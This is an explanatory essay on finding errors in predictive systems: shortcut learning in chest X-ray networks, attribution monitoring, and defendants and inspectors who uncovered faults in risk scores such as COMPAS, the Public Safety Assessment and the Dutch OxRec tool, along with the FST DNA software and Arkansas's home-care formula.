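Real networks can also recognise the drainage tube instead of the collapsed lung, and so do worst on untreated patients. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes one such network, trained on the NIH X-rays to recognise pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist labelled which test images showed the tube, called a chest drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The researchers found this by using a doctor's knowledge of the images and comparing the two groups, without an explanation of the network.

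In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could find such a shortcut without anyone labelling it. They built an extreme version of the problem from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Half of the 1,152 training images showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the other half showed neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

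The researchers started with a network already trained on X-rays and left it unchanged, training only a final weighted sum of its internal numbers. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, re-expressed those numbers as 12,288 features, of which only 64 are active at a time. Each feature is meant to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a tube or an edge. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated images with and without a collapsed lung. They had Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, describe what each feature highlighted and rate it from 0 to 10.

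In one version, the language model rated how clearly a feature marked a tube or similar equipment, and 24 features scored at least 8. In the other, which did not name drains as the target, it rated whether a feature marked anything that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung, and 38 features scored at least 8. Those 38 included features for drains, heart-monitor leads, image borders, and the words "portable" or "upright". Zech had noticed the word "portable" in individual heat maps eight years earlier.

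To make the network stop using these features, the researchers estimated the direction, v, in which its internal numbers changed when the features were present. They then added a penalty to training:

penalty = λ × (average of (∇s · v)²)

The term ∇s · v measures how much the diagnostic score, s, changes when the internal numbers move a little in direction v, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the score is 1 × collapse + 2 × tube, and v points along "tube". The score changes by 2 for each unit of tube, so the penalty is 4λ. Training can remove the penalty by reducing the tube weight to zero. The best versions used eight directions, which together captured almost all of the drain direction that the researchers had calculated separately from drain labels.

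| Training | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|
| Drain and diagnosis always together, no correction | 33.3% |
| Drain and diagnosis balanced | 56.0% |
| Always together, with the best penalties from the language model's ratings | equal to or above 56.0% |

The four groups were patients with and without a collapsed lung, each divided by whether they had a drain. Each group contained only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and any advantage over balanced training may be due to chance. The balanced network still misclassified nearly half the patients in its worst group.

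Although the language model did not see the drain labels, Fel and colleagues used them to balance the 600 images from which they calculated the directions, and to choose the settings that worked best on a validation set. A hospital that did not know about the drain could not have done either. The experiment shows that a language model can pick out a known shortcut from a list of features, which is a weaker result than finding an unknown one.

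Training against an explanation can also make the explanation less reliable. Fel and colleagues trained a network on photographs of birds, penalising it for using the background and letting the whole network change. When the penalty was fixed in one direction, the network began to represent the background in a different direction, and the original detector no longer detected it properly. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps raised accuracy in the worst group from about 85 to 95 per cent. The direction could not shift in the X-ray experiment because the internal numbers stayed fixed.

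### Shortcuts that nobody can see

A language model can describe a drain but would have trouble describing whatever reveals a patient's sex in a brain scan. Achara and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require anyone to recognise the cue, though someone must name the attribute they suspect, such as sex, and have it on record for the training patients.

One method compares three networks: the suspect diagnostic network, a second trained to make the same diagnosis from data balanced by sex, and a third trained to recognise sex. For every test image, a program divides each network's heat map into regions and ranks them by importance. It then takes each region's median rank across the dataset. If the median ranks for the suspect network are similar to those for the sex-recognising network, the suspect network may be using the same cues.

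Some resemblance is innocent, because all three networks might favour the middle of the image. A partial correlation removes the part that the balanced network can account for. Suppose the rankings of the suspect and sex-recognising networks correlate at 0.7, and their correlations with the balanced network are 0.6 and 0.5. The partial correlation is

(0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.58

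so most of the resemblance remains.

Achara and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays showing fluid around the lungs and on brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. They varied how strongly sex and diagnosis were linked in the training data, and the correlations changed in response. Weakening the suspect regions when the network ran also narrowed the accuracy gap for the worst group. This is better evidence than the correlations alone that those regions mattered.

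### Watching explanations over time

Some faults appear after a hospital starts using a model, so searching the training data can't reveal them. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, tracked feature attributions over time to detect such faults. They trained a model on one year of records to predict how long hospital procedures would take, then ran it on the next three years of records as if it were in use.

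The researchers divided each prediction's error among the inputs, rather than the prediction itself. Suppose knowing the operating room usually reduces the error by 2 points, but one month it increases the error by 3 points. Something has happened to that input, even if improvements elsewhere keep the total error steady.

The researchers planted one fault by swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through the records. They could not see the swap in the model's overall error, but the chart for one of the rooms showed when it began. The method can therefore detect this kind of fault, though the researchers knew where to look.

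They also found two problems they had not planted. In the first, the error linked to general anaesthesia rose sharply for a short time, which they traced to a temporary configuration problem in the electronic medical records. In the second, information about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, improved the predictions at first but gradually made them worse. New technology and staffing changes had altered the length of the procedure used to treat it.

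In both cases, the explanation raised the suspicion, and evidence from the hospital then showed the cause. The two cases need different repairs. A hospital can correct a configuration fault in its records and keep the model, but if the procedure itself has changed, the records are accurate and the model needs retraining on recent cases.

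## Prisoners and defendants who challenged a risk score

The researchers who tracked hospital procedures could rerun their own model, but a prisoner usually has only his completed form and its score, so he cannot test how changing one answer would affect the score. Glenn Rodríguez got around this by using other prisoners' forms.

### One wrong answer in New York

Rodríguez went to prison in 1990 at age 16, according to *Glenn Rodriguez*, a profile by his current employer, the Center for Community Alternatives. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler told the story of his parole hearings in two articles, *Code of Silence* in Washington Monthly and *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* in The New York Times (2017). New York's parole board turned him down in 2016 because of his high COMPAS score. Rudin, Wang and Coker point out in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018)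 that he noticed the wrong answer on his form only after that decision. Prison staff had supplied the incorrect data and admitted their mistake, according to *Transparency and Fairness in Algorithms and Criminal Justice* (2020), a presentation to New Mexico legislators.

Rodríguez could find the error by reading his own form, but he needed an explanation of COMPAS to show that it mattered. If the wrong answer had barely changed his score, the board could reasonably ignore it, but if it had caused his high-risk rating, the board had refused him parole on a false basis. The model's weights would have settled the question, but Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept them secret.

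Rodríguez therefore compared his form with those of prisoners whose answers differed from his only on the disputed question. This was an improvised counterfactual explanation, similar to the marker swaps on COVID-19 X-rays, except that he used prisoners COMPAS had already scored instead of a corrected version of his own form.

The comparison did not get his score corrected. When he returned to the parole board in 2017, the board had the same faulty score, and he still could not prove how the error had affected it. He argued that he deserved parole despite the score. The board agreed, and he left prison in mid-May.

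Wexler believes he might have gone home much earlier if he had been able to contest the calculation. That is plausible but hard to establish, because a low score does not guarantee parole in New York. Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in refusal, and most of those prisoners had low COMPAS scores. New York courts could have offered him little, because they overturn a refusal only if it is close to irrational, and even then they order a new interview instead of granting parole. The board went on using COMPAS, and the law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising its secrecy in 2023, according to Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023).

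### What the weights would have told him

A small invented score shows how much work the secrecy created. Suppose a parole board adds up these points and treats a total of 8 or more as high risk:

score = 2 × previous convictions + 4 if the prisoner has disciplinary problems + 1 if he has no job arranged + 3 if he is under 30

A 45-year-old has two convictions and no job arranged, and his form wrongly lists disciplinary problems. His score is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. He can work out alone in a minute that correcting the form takes away 4 points and leaves 5, so he would no longer be high risk.

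If the weights are secret, he has to find another prisoner over 30 with two convictions, no job arranged and no disciplinary problems. That man's score is 5, which is 4 points lower than his own, and the difference must come from the disputed answer, provided the form contains everything the score uses. If the closest match instead has only one conviction and a score of 3, the difference is 6, and part of it comes from the extra conviction. He then needs a third prisoner, with one conviction, disciplinary problems and no job, to separate the two effects. This man scores 7, so a conviction adds 2 points and the disputed answer adds 4.

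Exact matches become rarer as forms get longer. If any two prisoners had a 90 per cent chance of giving the same answer to each question, independently of their other answers, they would match on all 25 questions of a form about 7 per cent of the time, but on all 136 questions of a longer one only about once in 1.7 million comparisons.

Most of the 137 items that COMPAS collects measure a person's needs and are not used in the risk scores, according to the *Official Response to Science Advances* by equivant, formerly Northpointe. A prisoner who knew which items counted could ignore the rest and find matches much more easily, even without knowing the weights.

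The effect of a wrong answer is also hard to detect because COMPAS converts each person's raw score into a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a local population. A wrong answer can raise the raw score without changing the reported number, or raise it only slightly and still move the person into the next category. Even if two matched prisoners both score 8, the disputed answer may still affect the raw score.

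### A public formula in San Francisco

When a risk score's formula is public, anyone can check the arithmetic, but someone still has to do it in time. San Francisco judges deciding whom to release before trial used the Public Safety Assessment, a score that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation built from nine factors. A non-profit, the Pretrial Diversion Project, filled in the forms.

On 11 July 2017 a judge released Lamonte Mims, 19, a week after police arrested him for gun possession. Five days later he and an accomplice robbed Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer, at the Twin Peaks viewpoint, and the accomplice shot French dead. Prosecutors charged both with murder. Seven years later a jury convicted them, and both received life without parole, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *FANTASY DECUIR AND LAMONTE MIMS SENTENCED TO LIFE*.

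Mims's form gave him six points, which put him in an orange zone that allowed release with conditions. KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates* reports that he should have had two more for an earlier jail term in San Mateo County. Eight points would have put him in the red zone, which meant no release. The ninth question, on whether he had served a previous sentence, was marked "no", although he had served three months.

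ABC7 News says Mims gave that answer himself, but KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017) reports that the head of the Pretrial Diversion Project said her staff had miscounted his days in jail. The project acknowledged that the score was wrong and told the judges that it would not have recommended release if the score had been correct. A judge could still have released him, since the score is only advice.

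The lawyers could have found the mistake at the hearing, because the score came with Mims's criminal record. But the prosecutor told the judge that he had reviewed the assessment and that it appeared to take account of everything in his file. No one worked out the correct total until after French's death. Publishing a formula allows this kind of check but doesn't make anyone responsible for doing it.

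The project promised to retrain its staff in how to read jail sentences on criminal records. That addresses the cause, since the fault was in the input, not the formula. A spokesman for the district attorney told reporters that the calculations had been inaccurate "on many occasions", so the fault may not have been rare.

Publishing the formula also allowed people to dispute the formula itself. Tony Ribera, a former San Francisco police chief, objected that ten violent offences counted the same as three. A defendant scored by COMPAS could not raise such an objection, because he would not know how the tool counts violent offences.

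### Two sentences in Wisconsin

Paul Zilly persuaded a judge to shorten his sentence without learning anything about the weights behind his COMPAS risk score. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reports that he had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools, and that the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. At the hearing in February 2013, Judge James Babler saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime. Babler rejected the agreement and imposed two years in state prison, followed by three years of supervision.

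Zilly's public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, the creator of COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and did not like the idea of basing a decision on it alone. Babler then cut the prison term to 18 months. He said that without COMPAS he would probably have given that sentence in the first place.

Brennan testified about the score's purpose, and his testimony did not reveal a wrong answer or a calculation error. Only the judge addressed what would have happened without the score, and he estimated that it had added six months to the sentence. This is unusually direct evidence that a score affected a sentence, though it relies on a judge's view of his own reasoning nine months later. Even the reduced term was six months longer than the one the two sides had agreed on.

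Eric Loomis was charged with driving a stolen car and fleeing from police. In August 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced him to eight years and six months, citing his high COMPAS score. Loomis argued that using a score he could not examine violated his right to due process. He also suspected that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that Loomis could check the answers on his report and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings on reports containing one. These include warnings that the company treats the calculation as proprietary and does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that nobody had completed a study validating the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that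 some studies had raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as higher risk than it should.

Rodríguez had checked the answers, and that was not enough. The warnings are not enough either, because a judge learns from them to be cautious but not which way a score might be wrong or by how much. The law professor Brandon Garrett adds that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that a judge who doesn't know how much age or past crimes contributed to a score can't work out how far to adjust it for something the form leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme.

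The United States Supreme Court asked the government for its views on the Loomis case and then declined to hear it, as the legal blog Written Description (2017) records. The decision stands in Wisconsin, but it does not settle the constitutional question for the whole country. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that courts should not let companies withhold trade secrets from criminal defendants at all. She proposes that courts instead use protective orders, as they already do in civil cases, to let the defence examine the material but forbid passing it on to competitors.

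### Reconstructing COMPAS from its scores

Researchers with thousands of scores can do better than one prisoner with a few borrowed forms. ProPublica had obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Rudin and colleagues used them to test a formula in the company's guide for practitioners. In simplified notation, it is

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × work and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

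The w's are secret weights, and each of the last three inputs summarises several answers. Age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that can lower the score.

To isolate the effect of age, the team looked for people whose other inputs should add nothing. Someone arrested for the first time has an age at first arrest equal to his current age. If he also has the lowest possible value on the other three inputs, nobody his age can score lower. On a plot of every score against age, such people should form the bottom edge, which should be a straight line if the guide's formula is right.

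The team's fitted curve for the violence score falls by 0.205 points a year until about age 22, but by only 0.025 a year after about 48. Getting a year older therefore lowers the score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. The method assumes that, at most ages, the data include someone whose other inputs are as low as possible. The team could only partly check this assumption because it had none of the answers about work and education.

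The shape of this curve matters to the dispute over race because ProPublica's statistical model treated the effect of age as a straight line. Black defendants in Broward County were younger than white ones (median ages 27 and 33), so a model that gets the effect of age wrong can attribute some of it to race. After subtracting their age curve, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict what remained of the violence score. In their most accurate model, adding race reduced the typical error only from 0.450 to 0.439. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account. This doesn't rule out an indirect effect, since other inputs in their model could carry some of the same information as race.

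Northpointe replied that the guide gives "a clearly informal description" for practitioners and that the details of how the company transforms variables are beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues answered that the guide prints an equation, which readers will naturally take literally. They also took the reply as a sign that the company does transform age in some such way. The company neither confirmed the curve nor defended the straight line. The reconstruction probably showed that the guide was misleading, but it did not show that anyone's score was wrong.

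The company also pointed out that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring process. The people being scored do not have this access. An agency with it could in principle have recalculated Rodríguez's score using the corrected answer, so secrecy was not the only cause of his difficulty.

### Low scores for people with long records

Some scores looked too low. Rudin and colleagues list 19 people in the Florida data who had serious criminal histories but violence scores between 1 and 4 out of 10. Six had the lowest score, 1, including one person with 28 earlier charges, 11 for armed robbery.

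High scores would be less informative, because the secret questionnaire might contain risk factors missing from the public data. Those factors cannot explain a score that is too low. According to the guide, only the two age inputs lower a score, and the age curve is nearly flat for older people. The team therefore argues that these combinations should be impossible unless someone entered the criminal history incorrectly or left it out.

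Such omissions may occur when staff don't search other states' records. A Florida man with a score of 3 told Angwin and colleagues that he was surprised it was so low, since he had spent five years in prison in Massachusetts. COMPAS is supposed to include records from other states, but the score would have missed those years if staff had searched only Florida's.

Nobody has confirmed that any of the 19 scores was wrong, as Rudin and colleagues acknowledge. Confirming an error would require the person's completed form and the actual formula. The company replied that COMPAS counts arrests, while the team had counted charges. This weakens the comparison somewhat, because one arrest can produce many charges, and 28 charges need not mean 28 arrests. When the team repeated part of its analysis using arrests, the link between the general score and criminal history became somewhat clearer, but the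 team still could not recover the formula. The repeated analysis did not cover the 19 violence scores.

COMPAS gives some defendants low scores because it is designed to leave out the current charge. A man accused of kidnapping who had no earlier charges received a 1. A judge who doesn't know about this design could mistake the 1 for an assessment of the kidnapping case.

### What people can demand in Europe

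European law now gives some people the comparison that Rodríguez had to make for himself. In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the complaint of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result.

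Giving the customer a complex formula would not satisfy that duty, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. For the invented parole score, that would mean telling the prisoner that his total would have been 5 instead of 9 without the disciplinary entry. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

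A European prisoner could not simply rely on this ruling. A separate directive, not the GDPR, covers the processing of personal data by authorities that prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. In addition, the right concerns automated decisions, so a parole board that weighs a score with other evidence could argue that it made the decision itself.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to Rodríguez's situation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many that assess the risk of reoffending, when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights has the right to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the organisation that used the system, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not expressly require the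 organisation to reveal the weights or recalculate the score with a corrected answer.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as criminal justice, and 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems. Article 86 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so 2 December 2027 is the safer date to assume for the right as well. People scored with a published formula, such as the one used by the Dutch probation tool OxRec, can already recompute their scores without that right.

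## Errors found by checking published formulas and program code

Glenn Rodríguez could not recompute his COMPAS score because the company kept the weights secret, but the formula for OxRec, the Dutch probation service's reoffending score, is public. Its developers at the University of Oxford published the weights in 2016 and the Dutch version of the formula in January 2019. The software that the service began using in 2018 never calculated the published formula correctly. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate discovered this in 2025 by comparing the program's code with the published studies, and published its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, in February 2026.

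### How an OxRec score reaches a judge

OxRec estimates the chance that a person will reoffend within one or two years, with separate figures for any offence and for violent offences. The Dutch version uses 13 facts, including age, sex, length of detention, earlier violence, income, neighbourhood and drug use. It gives the risk as a percentage and a category. For any offence, a risk below 30 per cent is low and a risk above 50 per cent is high. For violent offences, the cut-offs are 10 and 30 per cent.

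A probation officer preparing advice on a suspect or prisoner gathers information about matters such as housing, work and addiction, then fills in OxRec. The software copies the percentage and category into the officer's report and immediately prompts the officer to enter their own final judgement. The report usually goes to the prosecutor or the court. An internal briefing, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), acknowledges that this advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial or impose a particular sentence.

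Officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. They could depart from the score if they gave reasons, and their final judgement matched it in 78 per cent of cases. That doesn't show how often the score changed their minds, since they might have reached the same judgement without it. But a training podcast told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, and some officers told the inspectors that the score could settle doubtful cases. The inspectors also found 97 published court rulings that mentioned an OxRec estimate, always for general reoffending.

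### Three defects in the program

OxRec has separate formulas for people who have been in prison and people who have not, because the second group reoffends less. The inspectors found that the software had swapped the formulas, so it overestimated the risk of reoffending for people who had not been in prison and underestimated it for people who had.

The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. On its own, this error would have lowered their scores, but because the formulas for the two groups were swapped, the software still applied the correct formula to them.

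The remaining defect was a wrong number in the software. The published formula for general reoffending adds 0.571 to a person's total for a drug problem, but the software added 0.512, so it slightly underestimated the risk for people with a drug problem.

The inspectors checked the program code, its design document and the record of past versions, and concluded that all three defects had been there since 2018.

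### The same man under both versions

Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, print the Dutch formulas. The weights for the individual facts come from the study that introduced OxRec, by Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*. For any offence within two years, the formula is

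risk = 1 − S^exp(m × (T − 0.0392))

T is the total of the weights for a person's answers. S is the share of people who would go two years without reoffending if the part in brackets were zero, and m controls how strongly the total affects the risk. The 0.0392 adjusts for a variable that the Dutch version leaves out. For people who have been detained, S is 0.4450 and m is 0.8604. For everyone else, S is 0.5612 and m is 0.7741.

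Take an invented man with a drug problem whose other answers add up to −0.4. (For simplicity, assume that the length of his detention adds nothing.) With the published weight for drugs, his total is −0.4 + 0.571 = 0.171. If he has been detained for a year, the calculation is

0.8604 × (0.171 − 0.0392) = 0.113

exp(0.113) = 1.120

1 − 0.4450^1.120 = 0.596

His risk is 59.6 per cent, which is high. The software gives him a total of 0.112 and uses the formula for people who have not been detained:

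0.7741 × (0.112 − 0.0392) = 0.056

exp(0.056) = 1.058

1 − 0.5612^1.058 = 0.457

The software therefore reports 45.7 per cent, which is medium. The table shows the same calculation for two other men who give the same answers but have a different history of detention.

| Detention | Published formula | Software |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 59.6%, high | 45.7%, medium |
| Four months | 59.6%, high | 57.8%, high |
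| None | 47.3%, medium | 57.8%, high |

Under the published formula, the man who has spent a year in prison is a greater risk than the man who has never been detained, but the software ranks them the other way round. Only the man detained for four months gets nearly the right score, because two of the defects cancel out, leaving only the wrong drug weight.

### Whose scores were wrong

To estimate the overall effect, the inspectors calculated the risk for every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They did this once with the formula as its developers intended it and once as the probation service applied it, then compared the risk categories.

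| Type of reoffending | Correct category | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent offence | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the estimate was too low in 75 per cent of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. The errors for violent reoffending averaged only about 1 point, because the two swapped formulas for violence are more alike.

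These percentages describe combinations of answers, not people. The inspectorate's account of its method mentions no weighting, so a combination that fits thousands of people apparently counted the same as one that fits nobody. This matters because the defects affected some groups much more than others. OxRec sorts detention into four lengths, three of which are six months or longer. An unweighted count therefore includes many combinations that describe long-term prisoners, whose scores the swap lowered.

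There were far fewer long-term prisoners among the 15,401 people whom Fazel and colleagues used to test OxRec in the Netherlands.

| Group in the Dutch test | Share of people | Effect of the first two defects |
|---|---|---|
| Not detained | 41% | Risk too high |
| Detained for less than six months | 45% | None |
| Detained for six months or more | 13% | Risk too low |

The length of detention was missing for the remaining 1 per cent. If the people probation officers assess resemble this sample, the swap raised about three times as many scores as it lowered. The inspectorate says that a correct calculation would usually have given a higher category, which may be true only if you count combinations rather than people. However, the sample dates from 2011 and 2012, and the wrong drug weight pushed some scores back down. Running both versions on the answers officers have recorded since 2018 would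 settle the question.

The inspectors' figure of 21 per cent also includes the effect of leaving two of the original variables, migration background and severe mental illness, out of the Dutch version, as well as the effect of programming mistakes. The justice ministry's response to the report, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), attributes the whole 21 per cent to defects in the implementation.

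The service left out migration background to avoid discriminating directly by ethnicity. It gives everyone 30.75 per cent of the weight for that factor, because 30.75 per cent of the Swedish prisoners in the original data were immigrants. The published weight is negative (−0.1275), which means the original model predicted a slightly lower risk of reoffending for immigrants than for otherwise identical people. Giving everyone the same share makes immigrants' scores slightly too high by the original model's standard, and everyone else's slightly too low. The software also assumes that nobody has a severe mental illness, so people who do have one get scores that are too low.

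Fazel and colleagues had considered this and reasoned that leaving out a variable adds the same constant to everybody's total, which no longer matters once the formula is readjusted to the Dutch reoffending rate. The inspectors object that this works for a group's average but not for an individual. Both points are correct, but the inspectors' objection matters more in sentencing because a judge is sentencing an individual.

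### Seven years without anyone noticing

Officers had little chance of spotting the errors. Their software showed them the result but not the weights, and neither 46 nor 60 per cent looks absurd for a man with a drug problem and a year in prison. They also often don't find out whether the people they assess reoffend, so they could not learn from experience that the scores were wrong.

AUC would not have revealed the swap either. Both formulas turn a higher total into a higher risk, so they rank people who have not been detained in the same order and give the same AUC for that group. Comparing predicted and actual reoffending rates would have worked better. In the Dutch test, 28 per cent of people who had not been detained reoffended within two years, against 44 per cent of former prisoners, so the software's predictions for the first group should have looked much too high. The service commissioned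 that test before adopting OxRec and did not repeat it afterwards.

Working out a few invented cases by hand and comparing the results with the program's output would have been a simpler precaution. Just one case of a person who had not been detained would have exposed the swap. The inspectors report that the service had too few software tests to catch the faults.

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck examined OxRec's published formula and argued that the neighbourhood score could act as a stand-in for ethnicity. The probation service and the responsible minister rejected the criticism, and the service took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination. Van Dijck could not have learned from the published formula that the service's computers were calculating something else.

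Still, the service's reports stated the percentage, so a defence lawyer with the client's 13 answers could have recalculated it in a few minutes with a calculator. But nobody had the job of checking it, as was also the case with Lamonte Mims's score in San Francisco.

The inspectors chose the probation service because its algorithms play a large part in advice to courts and because of the earlier concerns about discrimination, not because a score looked suspicious. Comparing the code with the publication therefore revealed an error that no one had suspected.

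### What a comparison with the code can find

The numbers 0.512 and 0.571 are clearly different, whereas a bright patch on a heat map is open to interpretation. Because the program's code produces the score, it shows the actual calculation, which a heat map can misrepresent. Once the inspectors had found the swapped formulas, they could confirm the error by running the calculation both ways.

Because this kind of check is exact, finding no errors is also informative. The inspectors examined three other scores, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, which the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and found no defects in how the software calculated them. However, the software did not calculate the combined score that the manuals require when an officer uses more than one of the three, so officers might make mistakes when combining the results themselves.

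However, this kind of comparison can only find where a program departs from its stated design. The inspectors called a risk category correct if it matched the one the developers' formula would give. They didn't check which version better predicted who reoffended. OxRec's weights come from 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and the Dutch service applies them to a group that includes suspects not yet convicted of anything. Even an error-free program would have limited accuracy, since the AUC in the Dutch test was only 0.68 for violent reoffending by former prisoners.

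The meaning of the inputs can also change while the code stays the same. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they worked at least four paid hours a month. Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after one's children. The inspectors found that 11 of the 13 definitions differed from the originals. A programmer comparing only the equations would miss this difference, because the variable is called "employment" in both.

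A code check is even less able to settle the dispute over discrimination, because OxRec's published design includes income and the neighbourhood score. The inspectors judged both against the standards of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which treats them as likely stand-ins for race or nationality and allows them only under strict conditions. They concluded that the service had not met those conditions. The service had said that the neighbourhood score changes the predicted risk by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. If so, removing it would reduce accuracy only slightly, which weakens the case for keeping it.

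### Repair and suspension

The service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025, after the inspectors' warning in July. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid mentions other adjustments to the software but doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether the service also corrected the six-month rule. For people detained for less than six months, the two mistakes had cancelled out, so correcting only the swap would have introduced a new error. The invented man with four months' detention would drop from 57.8 to 45.7 per cent. In the Dutch test, about three-quarters of the former prisoners had been detained for less than six months.

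The service kept using OxRec until the report was published on 12 February 2026, and then suspended it. Claudia van Bruggen, the junior justice minister, defended the delay in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (van Bruggen, 2026), saying officers had needed time to prepare new working arrangements. During the suspension, officers still assess the risk of reoffending, with measures such as a second officer's review in place of the score.

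When a member of parliament asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of the errors, Van Bruggen could not say. The inspectorate had not studied how the scores affected officers' advice, or how prosecutors and courts used that advice. The ministry maintains that nobody can now reconstruct the scores' effect, because every recommendation rested on human judgement. That is a fair answer for any single case. The service could still identify the people whose category was wrong, so that their lawyers could check whether the score had featured in the ruling, but neither government document proposes this.

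The service wants to use OxRec again once it has verified the whole program and carried out the inspectorate's other recommendations. In her answers of 4 March 2026, the latest official account, van Bruggen promised parliament a progress report for that autumn.

### Two programs opened by lawsuits

The Dutch inspectors had the authority to ask for the code, but in the United States, two comparable sets of errors were found only because people went to court.

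New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret mixtures of DNA, such as a swab from a gun that several people have touched. For each of several places in the genome, the program divides the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed to the mixture by its probability if he did not. It then multiplies these ratios together. The laboratory used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases from 2011 onwards and for years opposed defence lawyers' requests to examine the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to show the code to the defence in *United States v. Johnson*, a gun possession case.

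The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that the laboratory had not disclosed. It dropped a place in the genome from the calculation if the variants found there were, taken together, very common in the population. Suppose three places give ratios of 100, 50 and 0.2. Their product is 1,000, meaning that the evidence is 1,000 times more likely if the suspect contributed than if he did not. Dropping the third place, which favours the suspect, raises the result to 5,000. Dropping a place that counts against him would lower it.

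The laboratory defended the program, saying the change had not altered its underlying method. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence against Kevin Johnson, so the court did not have to decide whether the function had distorted his result. The laboratory replaced FST with a commercial program in 2017, and Caproni later allowed the code to become public. Matthews and colleagues, including Adams, then measured the function's effect in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019). The function had dropped data in 104 of 439 samples from the laboratory's validation study, and it skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample.

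In 2016, Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours of help disabled people received at home. Nurses had previously decided this using their own judgement. The formula sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and the assessor could not tell her why.

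Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people whose hours had been cut. The technology site The Verge reported in 2018 that the litigation had exposed two errors in the software. The software used a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes problems, and it coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. Like the swapped formulas in OxRec, these errors departed from the intended design, and the state could correct them.

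The state court ruled against the state because it had adopted the new system without giving the public proper notice, not because of those errors. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in 2017, and in 2018 the trial judge struck down the rule that had introduced it. The plaintiffs' wider complaint was that a fixed number of hours for each group left some of them without enough help to eat, wash or get out of bed, and correcting the code would not have resolved that.

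## Models that predict court rulings

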